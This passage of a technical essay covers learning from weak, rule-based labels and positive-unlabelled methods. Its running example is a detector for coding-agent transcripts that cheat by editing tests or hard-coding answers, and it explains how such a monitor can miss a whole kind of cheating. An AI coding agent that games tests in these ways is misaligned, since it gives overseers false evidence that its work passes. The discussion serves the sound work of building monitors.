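| Perhaps edited tests, otherwise honest | 10% | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Certainly hard-coded answers | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly honest | 0% | – | 0 |

A transcript that certainly contains hard-coded answers ranks below one that is 90% likely to be honest, and ties with the most obviously honest transcripts. If a fifth of the honest transcripts look at least slightly like edited tests, and so score above 0, the AUC for hard-coded answers against honest transcripts is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is worse than guessing. In practice, some detectors for coding agents have ranked last the positives that their rule missed.

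More data doesn't help, because the detector estimates the chance that a transcript is labelled positive, and for hard-coded answers that chance is 0. A hundred times as many transcripts would include 25,000 with hard-coded answers, all labelled negative. More data can also make the detector worse. A detector trained on few examples may give hard-coded answers a middling score because they resemble edited tests in some ways, but as it sees more examples it learns to tell the two apart and the score falls.

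The same goes for richer features. If x doesn't distinguish the two kinds at all, then the catch rate given x is 0.19 for both, and the benign case applies. A detector that reads only the agent's closing remarks might therefore find hard-coded answers that a detector reading the whole transcript ranks at the bottom. (It would probably be a worse detector of edited tests.)

The ranking can be wrong even when the catch rate is above 0. A more probable case ranks below a less probable one whenever its catch rate is lower by a larger factor than its probability is higher. In the table, a case that is certain to be hard-coding ranks below the 10% case unless the rule catches more than 3.8% of hard-coded answers, or at least 10 of the 250. Even then, a real detector might not learn to recognize hard-coding from ten examples.

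Simulations give some idea of the damage when the catch rate varies but is never zero. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, simulated patients whose diagnosis may come after the study ends, so some patients with the disease have no label. The basic set-up had 4,000 patients, of whom half had the disease, and half of those went undiagnosed. A model trained on the true labels had an AUC of 0.90. A logistic regression that counted every undiagnosed patient as healthy also reached 0.90 when diagnosis didn't depend on the patient's features. Its AUC fell to 0.81 when diagnosis depended on features unrelated to the disease, and to 0.75 when the patients at highest risk tended to be diagnosed late. These losses are moderate, but the simulated catch rates varied smoothly, and a narrow rule can have a much sharper boundary between what it catches and what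 it misses.

### What the corrections assume

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning has many methods to correct for missing labels. Under the right assumptions, most of them can correct for a rule that catches some kinds of positive cases more often than others, but not for kinds the rule never catches.

**Estimating how many positives there are.** Because the number of flagged cases is known, the number of positives determines the average catch rate, and vice versa. Neither can be determined from the data without further assumptions, since few labels could mean few positives, or many positives and a rule that rarely flags them. The usual assumption is that some region of the feature space contains only positives, so the labelled share of that region gives c. A weaker assumption, irreducibility, is that the negatives don't include a group with the same feature distribution as the positives. *Mixture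 Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that even under this assumption, an estimate can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

With two kinds of cheating, the flagged transcripts all have edited tests, so such an estimator searches the unmatched ones for similar transcripts. If all goes well, it estimates 250 cheating transcripts and a catch rate of 0.38, and it classifies the hard-coded answers as honest. Supplying the true total of 500 doesn't help. That total implies a catch rate of 0.19, and dividing by 0.19 turns the score for edited tests into a "probability" of 2 and leaves the score for hard-coded answers at 0. The impossible value is at least a warning that the catch rate isn't constant.

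*Class Prior Estimation with Biased Positives and Unlabeled Examples* (Jain, Delano and colleagues, 2020) allows for several kinds of positive that the rule catches at different rates. The method groups the labelled positives into clusters, assigns each unlabelled case to the nearest cluster, estimates the share of positives within each cluster, and adds up the results. This would work well for a rule that caught 38% of one kind and 5% of another, provided the kinds were distinct enough to form clusters. A kind that the rule never catches has no cluster, because the clusters are formed only from labelled positives.

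**Correcting the loss.** Another approach changes how much each case counts in training. If the rule catches 38% of edited tests, each flagged transcript represents 1 / 0.38 = 2.63 transcripts of that kind. Bekker and colleagues count it as a positive with weight 2.63 and also as a negative with weight −1.63. The negative weight cancels the similar positives that the rule missed and that were wrongly labelled negative. For the 95 correctly flagged transcripts, the weights add up to 250 positives and −155 negatives, which matches the 155 edited-test transcripts that the rule missed.

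None of this affects the 250 transcripts with hard-coded answers, which still count as negatives. With the average catch rate of 0.19 instead, the weights add up to 500 positives and −405 negatives, which are the right totals, but all of those weights belong to transcripts with edited tests. The correction therefore cancels 405 false negatives among the transcripts with edited tests, where there are only 155, and none of the 250 among those with hard-coded answers.

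Bekker and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is unbiased when the catch rates are known, and they give a formula for the bias when the rates are estimated. If a positive's true catch rate is 0, the bias doesn't depend on its estimated rate. Such a case never receives a label, so it never receives a corrected weight and counts as a negative in the expected loss.

The requirement is explicit in newer methods. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) assumes that e(x) is above 0 for practically every positive. Its motivating example is a security blocklist, which tends to contain the widely known types of malicious traffic. The method also needs a confidence score for each labelled positive, such as the share of annotators who called it positive. Dividing the estimated chance of a label by this confidence gives the catch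 rate, and labelled positives of a rarely caught type then get more weight. The confidences needn't be accurate probabilities, as long as their order is right. The method is an advance for unevenly caught positives, but it can't help with a type that isn't on the blocklist at all, because there is no labelled example to reweight.

Some corrected losses assume that the unlabelled cases are a separate sample of the whole population. A rule instead takes its positives out of the same collection, so positives are rarer among the unmatched cases than overall. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that this biases such methods and gives a simple fix, which is to include the labelled positives with the unlabelled cases when computing the unlabelled part of the loss.

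**Modelling the catch rate.** One can also try to learn e(x) and p(x) together, but the data depend only on their product. A score of 0.1 fits either a 10% chance of cheating with a rule that catches every case, or certain cheating with a rule that catches one case in ten. Weng and Engelhard point out that one can even swap the two functions without changing the fit.

This happened in the basic simulation, where a model that let both functions use all the features had an average AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.81 from simply counting undiagnosed patients as healthy. When diagnosis didn't depend on the features and no correction was needed, the same model scored 0.24, meaning it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones. A version that knew which features affected diagnosis, and used only those for e(x), reached 0.90 in both settings.

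Bekker and colleagues likewise propose restricting e(x) to some of the features. The simplest version splits the collection into groups that agree on those features, so that the catch rate is constant within each group, and then treats each group as the benign case. Someone who wrote the rule is better placed than most to name the right features. But if one of them is whether the program contains hard-coded answers, the group with hard-coded answers contains no flagged cases from which to estimate its catch rate.

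Other work restricts the shape of the functions. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that the parameters can be recovered if both functions are logistic curves with different parameters. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) adds that this holds only up to swapping the two functions, so a further condition is needed to tell which is which. A logistic curve can get close to 0 but never reaches it, so these models assume there is no complete blind spot. Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, avoid estimating catch rates. They still need an assumption about how positives come to be labelled, but it is more general than several earlier ones.

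**Leaving unmatched cases out** is the only one of the four options that stops training the detector to call uncaught positives negative. It requires another source of negatives, usually a second rule. (Learning from positives alone is possible, but Elkan and Noto note that the results depend heavily on settings that nobody knows how to choose.) With two rules, the detector's score approaches the chance that x gets a positive label divided by the chance that it gets any label. For hard-coded answers that both rules ignore, this ratio is 0 / 0. The training data include none of these answers, so their score depends on what they have in common with the labelled cases. That may be enough, as it was for many of the uncovered film reviews.

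If the second rule labels any of them honest, the fraction becomes 0 divided by a positive number, so the score is again 0. The earlier rule for honest transcripts would cause this despite its high precision.

The best treatment of unmatched cases depends on whether the rule's catch rate is constant across positive cases. If it is, labelling unmatched cases negative adds thousands of honest examples without distorting the ranking, so leaving them out wastes data. But if the rule has a blind spot, those negative labels are the main reason the detector learns to miss the same cases.

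### Why the data cannot settle it

The rule's labels and the unmatched cases aren't enough to check which situation applies before choosing, because they can't show whether there is a kind of positive that the rule never catches.

Two companies could have identical collections of 10,000 transcripts and use the same test-file rule. The first forbids hard-coded answers, so it has 500 cheating transcripts and the rule catches 19% of them. The second allows hard-coded answers, perhaps because its agents write throwaway demonstrations, so it has 250 cheating transcripts and the rule catches 38%. The features and weak labels are the same at both companies, so any training method, correction or diagnostic test will give both the same result. That result can't be right about hard-coded answers at both.

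*Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) makes the same point with algebra, in a setting where the labelled and unlabelled cases come from different sources. If a given frequency of positives fits the data, every smaller frequency fits too, because one can move the surplus positives into the negative class. *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) shows that infinitely many pairs of catch rate and class probability explain the same labels. One of these pairs has a catch rate of 1 everywhere, meaning the rule missed no positives.

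They also prove that the catch rate can be recovered if the features determine the class. In that case p(x) is either 0 or 1, and the detector's score on a positive equals the catch rate. The proof still requires every positive to have some chance of being labelled. The method treats a score of 0 as a negative, so at the first company it would classify all 250 transcripts with hard-coded answers as honest.

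Only information from outside the rule can distinguish the two companies. It could come from another rule that catches some hard-coded answers, or from people checking unmatched transcripts against the company's policy. If they read the highest-scoring unmatched transcripts, they will mostly find more edited tests, of which the rule missed 155, because the hard-coded answers have the lowest scores. But a random sample of 200 unmatched transcripts would contain about five with hard-coded answers, and the chance of it containing none is below 1%.

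## Experiments on text classification

For decades, text classification researchers have had the gold labels needed to check for missed cases. Their main experiments date from 2003 to 2023 and used models much weaker than today's, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The experiments still help show how classifiers come to copy their labeling rules and what prevents it.

### Opinions in news reports

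Riloff and Wiebe wanted to separate subjective sentences, which express an opinion, emotion or speculation, from objective ones. An earlier study had found that 44% of the sentences in ordinary news articles were subjective, so sorting whole articles would not have been enough. They started from lists of clue words and phrases. Strong clues, such as "odious" and "scumbag", seldom appear without a subjective meaning, while weak clues are common in both kinds of sentence.

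One rule labelled a sentence subjective if it contained at least two strong clues. The other labelled a sentence objective if it and its two neighbours together contained no strong clue and at most one weak clue. The objective rule was based on the absence of clues because a sentence with factual words can still express an opinion, as a sarcastic remark about stock prices does. On 2,197 hand-annotated sentences, 59% of them subjective, the subjective rule had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 31.9%. The objective rule had a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 16.4%.

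Riloff and Wiebe then ran both rules on 302,163 unlabelled sentences of foreign news in English. The rules labelled 20% of the sentences, about 44,300 as subjective and 17,000 as objective. They trained on 17,000 of each.

The training produced a set of grammatical patterns. A parser identified the subject, verb and object of each sentence, and a program filled 13 templates with every combination of words that occurred in the training sentences. One pattern has "dealt" as its verb and "blow" as its object, so it matches "The experience dealt a stiff blow to his pride" and would still match with another adjective in place of "stiff". Each pattern's score was the share of its occurrences that were in sentences labelled subjective. A total of 17,073 patterns occurred at least twice and scored 60% or more.

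Some of these patterns would have been hard to think of. "The fact is" occurred 12 times and "is a fact" 38 times, always in sentences labelled subjective, presumably because people use these phrases when somebody disagrees. "Was asked" occurred only in subjective sentences, while 63% of the sentences with "asked" in the active voice were subjective. Riloff and Wiebe looked at the sentences and found that journalists often use the passive when someone has to give an opinion.

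These percentages come from weak labels, and precision was lower on gold labels. Riloff and Wiebe tested 18 selections of patterns, from lenient to strict, on another 3,947 hand-annotated sentences. Between 71% and 85% of the matches were in subjective sentences, so even the patterns with a perfect score in training were wrong about 15% of the time or more.

The extended subjective rule used only patterns that had occurred at least ten times and never in a sentence labelled objective. In addition to the sentences matched by the original rule, it also matched those with two such patterns, or with one pattern and one of the original clues. Recall rose from 32.9% to 40.1%, and precision fell from 91.3% to 90.2%. (The paper gives slightly different starting figures in two places.) By these figures, the extended rule flagged about 110 more sentences, roughly 85% of them subjective. Some of its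 patterns, such as "voiced" and "on the pretext of", share no content words with the clue lists.

They also used the patterns to label another 9,500 sentences and trained again. This second round produced 4,248 new patterns, which together raised recall by 2 to 4 points and lowered precision by 0.5 to 2 points.

The experiment tests whether a detector can find more instances of what its rule was written to find, in this case opinions expressed in other words. It can, provided that those words also occur in sentences with strong clues. Deadpan criticism that never comes with such clues is harder to detect, and the training labels added to the difficulty. The rules could only label a sentence without a strong clue objective or leave it unlabelled, so any opinion of this kind that received a label was wrongly labelled objective. If the objective rule was as precise on the large collection as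 on the test set, about 3,000 of the 17,000 training sentences labelled objective were opinions without a strong clue.

### A classifier and a self-training loop

In *Finding Mutual Benefit between Subjectivity Analysis and Information Extraction*, Wiebe and Riloff (2011) repeated their earlier work with the final version of their annotated corpus, which has 9,732 sentences, 55% of them subjective. They wanted to filter out opinions before a program extracts facts from the news, because the program can mistake "The Parliament exploded into fury" for a report of a bombing.

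The subjective rule now had a precision of 91.7% and a recall of 30.9%. The objective rule, which allowed two weak clues instead of one, had a precision of 83% and a recall of 32.8%. When Wiebe and Riloff added the learned patterns to the strong clues, the subjective rule's recall rose by 19.8 points to 50.7%, and its precision fell by 7.3 points to 84.4%. Recall rose much more than in 2003, but precision also fell more, since only about three quarters of the newly flagged sentences were subjective.

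The paper also contains good evidence that gaps in a word list make the negative labels less accurate. The objective rule depends on the absence of clues, so it can mislabel a subjective sentence whose opinion words are missing from the list. Wiebe and Riloff had extended their clue lists with subjective nouns, such as "bully", that a program had proposed and one of the two researchers had checked in three to four hours. Without these nouns, the rule labelled more sentences, but its precision fell by 9.4 points to 73.6%, which they considered too low for training.

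The detector was a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs with each label and combines the counts as if the features were independent. The features recorded whether a sentence contained none, one, or at least two of each type of item: strong clues, weak clues, learned patterns, and parts of speech such as adjectives and pronouns. Other features recorded the same counts for the neighbouring sentences. After training, the detector relabelled the collection, and the program used the new labels to learn new patterns and train a new detector. Researchers call this self-training, because the detector's own predictions become its training labels.

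This detector's features included the same information the rules had used. In the first round, every sentence labelled subjective had at least two strong clues and every sentence labelled objective had none, so one feature was enough to reproduce the labels. Naive Bayes still gave weight to the other features, because it estimates each feature's weight separately. Those features determined how the detector classified a sentence with exactly one strong clue, which neither rule would label. But having no strong clue counted heavily towards "objective" by itself, at least until later rounds changed the labels.

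The final detector had a precision of 72.7% and a recall of 84.8%. Its F-measure, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was 78.3%. An earlier classifier trained on hand-labelled sentences had reached 79.3% on similar data. Wiebe and Riloff concluded that their system rivalled supervised training, which is fair, but the F-measure makes the detector look better than it is, because calling every sentence subjective would give 71%. The detector found most of the opinions that the rule missed, but it also flagged about 39% of the objective sentences as subjective, compared with 3 or 4% for the rule. The overall recall doesn't show how well it detected opinions with no strong clue.

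### Deleting the trigger words

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, tested how much it helps to delete a rule's trigger words from the training text. The triggers were a few seed words for each topic, and each document got the topic whose seed words it contained most often. In their examples, an online post about pointless car options was mislabeled "computer" because it mentioned power windows, and a post about an abortion protest was mislabeled "science" because it mentioned a circuit judge.

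A common way to deal with such errors is to train a classifier on all the weak labels, keep the labels it is most confident about, and train again on those. The possible gain is large. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, a classifier trained on all the labels scored 80.1%, and one trained on only the correct labels scored 90.6%. But the first classifier was often just as confident about the wrong labels as about the right ones.

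To find out why selecting labels by confidence had failed, Dong and colleagues made a second set of labels for the same documents, with the same error rate and the same confusions between topics, but with the errors on randomly chosen documents. A classifier trained on these labels was less confident about the wrong ones, so selection by confidence worked. The failure was therefore due to the pattern of the real errors rather than their number. They all came with a seed word, and the classifier had learned to predict the topic from that word.

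Their remedy is to delete the seed words from each document before training the classifier used to assess the labels. The classifier can then use only the remaining text, which in a post about power windows doesn't look like a discussion of computers. They kept the half of the labels with the highest confidence, treated the other documents as unlabelled, and trained a detector through five rounds of self-training. The classifier was BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

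The table shows Dong and colleagues' results on six datasets. The scores are F-measures averaged over the topics, and the last column is an ideal that requires gold labels.

| Dataset | Documents with a weak label | Wrong weak labels | All labels used | Seed words deleted | Random words deleted | Only correct labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 27% | 16% | 83.9 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
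| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 43% | 13% | 80.1 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 59% | 26% | 69.0 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 72% | 11% | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 93.9 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 63% | 32% | 68.7 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 92.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 9% | 28% | 71.3 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |

Deleting the seed words added 6 to 11 points on four of the six datasets. On the New York Times articles with 26 topics, selecting labels by confidence without deleting the seed words lowered the score from 68.7 to 58.6, so using a classifier that has learned the rule to find the rule's mistakes can make results worse. Deletion made little difference on AG News and none on the film reviews, the only dataset where the seed words label as few documents as a narrow rule would. Fewer than 500 film reviews remained after selection, and they are short,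 so perhaps there was too little other text to learn from.

Sometimes nobody knows the seed words any more, for example because they got lost when several datasets were merged. For this case, Dong and colleagues delete most of the words in each document at random. This works if the seed words are gone and at least one other word that indicates the topic is left. If each word disappears with probability p, and a document has s seed words and n other informative words, the chance of both is

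pˢ × (1 − pⁿ).

The chance of success is largest when pⁿ = s / (s + n). With one seed word and 140 informative words, as in a typical newsgroup post, the best choice is to delete 97% of the words, which gives a 96% chance of success. A typical film review has only 13 informative words, so the best deletion rate falls to 82% and the chance of success to 76%.

Random deletion also makes overfitting harder in general, and that alone could have explained the gains. To test this, Dong and colleagues repeated the random deletion on the newsgroup posts but always kept the seed words. Performance was significantly worse than with ordinary random deletion, although each document differed by only one or two words. When they deleted the seed words first, further random deletion helped only slightly. This is fairly convincing evidence that the classifier was relying on the seed words and that this caused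 much of the harm to its performance.

The method needs a trigger that can be deleted. It brought no significant improvement for X-Class, which labels documents by their overall similarity to a topic, so no single word determines the label. Applying the method to the test-file rule would require removing every trace of the edited file from the transcript, including the agent's remarks about it.

Deletion also can't add anything that the labelled documents lack. Every topic in these datasets has seed words, so the experiment tests whether a detector recognises further documents on the same topics, not whether it finds a kind of document that no seed word matches. The scores aren't reported separately for documents with and without seed words.

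### Learning where a rule overreaches

One can try to learn when to trust the trigger instead of hiding it. People often write a rule after looking at one example, and they tend to generalise too far. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "I highly recommend this modest priced cellular phone". The sentence suggests the rule that "highly recommend" means a positive review, but this rule mislabels a review from a customer who would highly recommend the phone "if it weren't for their poor service".

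The ImplyLoss method keeps each rule together with the example it came from, called its exemplar. It trains the detector at the same time as a second network, which estimates the chance that a rule really applies to each case it fires on. In the second network's training data, each rule is marked as applying to its exemplar and as not applying to any hand-labelled case it gets wrong.

On unlabelled cases, a penalty connects the two networks. If r is the estimated chance that the rule applies, and y is the probability that the detector gives to the rule's label, the penalty is

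−log(1 − r × (1 − y)).

The penalty is large only if the rule seems to apply and the detector rejects the rule's label. With r = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the penalty is 1.66, and training can reduce it either by changing the detector's answer or by lowering r, the estimated probability that the rule applies. If r falls to 0.1, the penalty is only 0.09, and the label has almost no influence on the detector.

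The largest gain was in classifying questions by the type of answer they require. Awasthi and colleagues labelled 68 questions and spent 90 minutes turning them into 68 rules, which covered 95% of the unlabelled questions but were right only 64% of the time. A classifier trained on the 68 labelled questions alone had an accuracy of 72.9%. ImplyLoss added 11.7 points, while the best other method they tried added 0.3. After the second network removed the labels it scored as unreliable, 98% of the remaining labels were correct.

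The exemplars contributed little to this improvement. When Awasthi and colleagues trained the network without the information that each rule applies to its exemplar, accuracy on the questions fell from 84.5% to 83.8%. On three other tasks it changed by 0.3 points or less, rising on one of them. Most of the benefit must have come from the hand-labelled cases and from the penalty, through which the rules and the detector constrain one another.

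ImplyLoss restricts rules that fire too widely, whereas narrow rules fire too rarely. Of the five tasks, the closest to the narrow-rule case is detecting spam in text messages, where 73 rules covered 40% of the messages with a precision of 97.3%. The rules alone had an F-measure of 48.4. A detector trained on 69 hand-labelled messages reached 89.0, adding the rules' labels by simple majority vote raised this to 92.5, and ImplyLoss reached 93.2. With rules this precise, learning where they overreach therefore added less than a point. The experiment mostly tests label correction, and if the detector also finds spam that no rule matches, it may have learned this from the hand-labelled messages.

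### Letting the detector label the uncovered cases

ImplyLoss, like most earlier methods, doesn't train on cases that no rule covers. Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, counted how much this leaves out. On average over six standard tasks, the rules covered only 60% of the cases. Their system, ASTRA, lets the detector label the rest and weighs its labels against those of the rules:

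1. A detector, called the student, trains on a small hand-labelled set, of about 70 to 100 cases in most of the tasks.
2. The student labels every unlabelled case.
3. A second network, the teacher, gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each rule that fired on a case and to the student, and combines their labels accordingly. The weights differ from case to case, so the teacher can trust a rule in one context and ignore it in another.
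4. The student trains on the combined labels and then again on the hand-labelled set, and the process returns to step 2.

The teacher learns its weights from the hand-labelled cases. Training on unlabelled cases favours weights that produce a decisive label, and therefore sources that agree with each other.

The table compares ASTRA with three other methods. The scores are accuracies for the questions, YouTube and census tasks, and F-measures for the others.

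| Task | Coverage of the rules | Hand labels only | Self-training without rules | ImplyLoss | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 95% | 66.5 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Text-message spam | 40% | 93.3 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| YouTube comment spam | 87% | 91.0 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Income from census data | 100% | 75.8 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
| Restaurant queries | 14% | 74.7 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
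| Married couples in the news | 25% | 47.9 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 62.3 |

ASTRA had the best score on every task, though its lead varied among the three tasks with low coverage. It was almost 11 points ahead of the next best method in finding married couples, but only about one point ahead on restaurant queries. On text-message spam, self-training without any rules was practically as good. ImplyLoss did worse on the question types here than in its own paper, probably because Karamanolakis and colleagues averaged over several random choices of the hand-labelled questions.

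To test sparse rules, Karamanolakis and colleagues removed most of the rules for YouTube spam. With 10% of them left, ASTRA outperformed ImplyLoss by 12% and Snorkel by 19%. The task has only ten rules, so this amounts to training with a single randomly chosen rule and repeating the experiment with different choices. This is the closest these experiments come to testing one narrow rule, and the result is encouraging. But all the methods also had 100 hand-labelled comments, which a project relying on rules alone would lack.

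The student's labels mattered for most of the tasks. When the teacher could not use them, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.4% on YouTube spam and from 80.3% to 75.3% on question types. The score on text-message spam, where the rules are the most precise, didn't fall.

Karamanolakis and colleagues also show questions that no rule matched. The student correctly classified "Which president was unmarried?" as asking for a person and "How fast is alcohol absorbed?" as asking for a number. The rules were written for these types of question but didn't cover this wording.

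On an uncovered case, however, the teacher has nothing to compare the student with. If a is the weight it gives to the student, the combined label is

a × (student's label) + (1 − a) × (an even guess).

Suppose the student gives a message a 90% chance of being spam. With a = 1 the combined label is also 90%, and with a = 0.5 it is 70%. The teacher can make the label less certain but can't reverse it, and its bias towards decisive labels pushes a upwards. A student that is confidently wrong about a whole kind of case will therefore tend to be trained on its own mistake. Something similar can happen even when a rule fires. For "What is Australia's national flower?", the teacher gave no weight to the one matching rule and full weight to the student's wrong prediction.

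Only ASTRA's hand-labelled set can correct such a mistake, and only if it contains cases of that kind. None of the six tasks was designed to check this. One way to do so would be to remove every rule that catches one kind of spam and then measure recall on that kind.

### What language models changed

In these experiments, the rules made up for a shortage of hand-labelled text. That shortage matters much less now that people can describe a category in a prompt and have a large language model classify the text. *A Benchmark on Extremely Weakly Supervised Text Classification* (2023) found that neither prompts nor seed words were yet clearly better, and that seed-word methods were less sensitive to changes in the words or instructions people supplied.

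Two years later, prompting did well on the task that Riloff and Wiebe had started with. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to separate subjective from objective sentences in news articles. In preliminary tests on English, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, reached an average F-measure of 0.70 over the two classes after training on hand-labelled sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model for its time, reached 0.76 with a detailed prompt and six labelled examples.

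The prompt made a large difference to the score. With only a basic instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.54, and only 32% of the sentences it labeled subjective were subjective. A description based on the annotators' guidelines raised the score to 0.66, and the six examples accounted for the rest of the improvement. A model used this way isn't trained on rule-made labels, so it can't learn their blind spots, but it can still make systematic errors about what belongs in the category.

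Language models can also write the rules. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, point out that such rules are often shallow and rely on particular words, much like hand-written ones. Their system, EXPONA, therefore adds rules based on the meaning of a text, and small classifiers that are trained on a few gold labels and abstain when their confidence is low. Over eleven datasets, its rules covered 98.9% of the cases on average, and detectors trained on the labels had F-measures 3 to 46% higher than with earlier automatic methods. Blind spots can remain even with coverage this high, because a case counts as covered even if a rule labels it incorrectly.

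Researchers still use hand-designed rules where labelling is slow even for experts. *SALUS* (2026) uses them to find errors in benchmarks that test how well models turn questions into database queries. Checking a benchmark's own answers requires expensive expert review, so the rules combine several imperfect signs, such as whether the queries return consistent results.

Other projects have replaced the combination of many rules with a language model that classifies cases one at a time. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), one model proposes passages that may mention a dataset, and a stronger language model accepts or rejects each of them in context. The accepted passages help train the final system, while people still prepare the gold labels for evaluation. The stronger model can remove false positives, but it checks only the proposed passages,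 so any mentions the first model missed are also missing from the training data.

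## Benchmarks against hand-labelled data

A project that trains a classifier on rule labels still needs some hand-labelled cases, at least to test the classifier, and it could also train on those cases directly. Benchmarks built from public datasets give the best evidence of how much the rules add beyond that, though most of their scores combine the cases that the rules cover with the cases they don't.

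### The WRENCH results

Before the WRENCH benchmark, studies could use datasets of the same name with quite different rules, which made their scores hard to compare. WRENCH provides a fixed set of data and rules, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare more than 120 variants of training methods. Fourteen of its 22 datasets are classification tasks, such as spotting spam or telling whether a video frame shows basketball being played. In the other eight, the task is to mark names or other terms in text. The rules come from earlier studies, and each dataset has between 3 and 164 of them.

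Few of these rules are both narrow and precise. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives averages for six of the datasets. The average rule for IMDb film reviews covers 24% of the reviews and is right 70% of the time. The exception is text-message spam, where the rules are very precise and each covers only 0.7% of the messages on average.

On text classification, a trained classifier usually beat the rules' combined vote by a wide margin. Huang and colleagues report 71% accuracy for the majority vote on IMDb, and a classifier trained on that vote's labels with COSINE reached 88.5%. On Yelp reviews, where the votes were combined differently, training a classifier raised accuracy from 69% to 95.5%.

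The gain almost disappeared on the eight tagging tasks, where the majority vote had an average F-measure of 64.4 and BERT trained on it had 65.6. On restaurant queries, where the rules cover very little, training lowered the score from 48.7 to 43.0, while BERT trained on gold labels scored 78.9. On the Snorkel project's task of linking chemicals to diseases, a combined vote without a detector scored highest, at 69.6. The best detector trained on rule labels scored 61.4, and one trained on gold labels scored 65.9.

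The table shows the best results on seven of the classification tasks. The scores for spam and basketball are F-measures, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | Number of rules | Best detector trained on rule labels | Best detector trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 73 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 5 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| News topics | 9 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
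| Question types | 68 | 82.4 | 96.7 |
| Chemical–protein relations | 26 | 61.6 | 89.8 |
| Basketball in video frames | 4 | 43.2 | 65.0 |

The figures in the rule-label column are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from dozens of methods. Even so, the spam result is impressive for narrow rules. The rules label only about 40% of the messages, but the detector trained with them did as well as one trained on gold labels for all the messages.

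### Gold labels used for tuning

Gold labels were not used to train the WRENCH detectors, but they were used to help choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. The validation sets that supplied these labels were large, with 500 messages for the spam task and 12,000 articles for news topics. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if one trained on these validation examples instead.

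"Weaker Than You Think" (Zhu et al., 2023) tested five training methods, from plain fine-tuning on the weak labels to COSINE, on eight WRENCH datasets. Fine-tuning the same language model, RoBERTa, on the hand-labelled validation examples alone beat all five methods on almost every dataset.

Next they chose the settings without gold labels, by how well each detector matched the rules' labels on the validation cases. The detectors were then hardly better than the weak labels themselves, and settings picked at random did just as well. This may be because, as the training curves show, RoBERTa's predictions match the gold labels better than the weak ones early in training but later drift towards the weak labels. Without gold labels, nobody can tell when to stop training. Versions of the model pretrained on far less text fitted the weak labels sooner and had difficulty exceeding their accuracy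 at any point.

Fine-tuning directly on hand-labelled examples needed few of them to outperform COSINE. COSINE was ahead with fewer than five examples per class, but with ten per class, fine-tuning overtook it on three of the four text classification tasks. For relation classification, 10 to 20 per class were often enough. For named-entity recognition, fine-tuning needed 50 hand-labelled sentences to overtake COSINE on one dataset and 400 on the other, though 400 was only 0.3% of the number of rule-labelled sentences.

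Zhu and colleagues combined both kinds of label by training detectors on the weak labels and then on the hand labels, the order ASTRA also follows in each round. With 50 hand labels per class, this improved results by less than 1% over the hand labels alone on six of the eight datasets. The simplest method, plain fine-tuning on one set and then the other, did at least as well as COSINE.

The most useful hand labels were those that contradicted the rules. Performance was best when about half of the hand labels agreed with the weak labels, and it dropped substantially when more than 70% did. Hand labels will nearly always agree with a very precise rule on the cases it covers, so a project with such rules should probably hand-label cases that no rule matches.

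When one class is rare, finding ten examples of each class takes more labelling than "ten per class" suggests. On unbalanced datasets, Zhu and colleagues drew cases at random, so "ten per class" in a two-class task means 20 random cases, whatever their class. In the transcript example, 20 random transcripts would contain about one instance of cheating, and someone would have to read about 200 to find ten.

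### Harder tasks and better rules

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that the old benchmarks were too easy because most have only a few classes of similar size and need no special knowledge. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, includes bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents, requests to a voice assistant, and clauses in online terms of service that may be unfair to consumers. A law student on the team wrote the rules for the terms-of-service clauses.

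They measured the crossover point, the number of hand labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with the better of two alternatives: training on rule labels, or training on rule labels and then on the same hand labels. The crossover came at fewer than 200 hand labels on four of six older WRENCH tasks, but at more than 1,000 on the bank questions and on a set of product reviews with 31 categories. On the terms of service, where over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, training on hand labels alone did not catch up within the 200 labels available.

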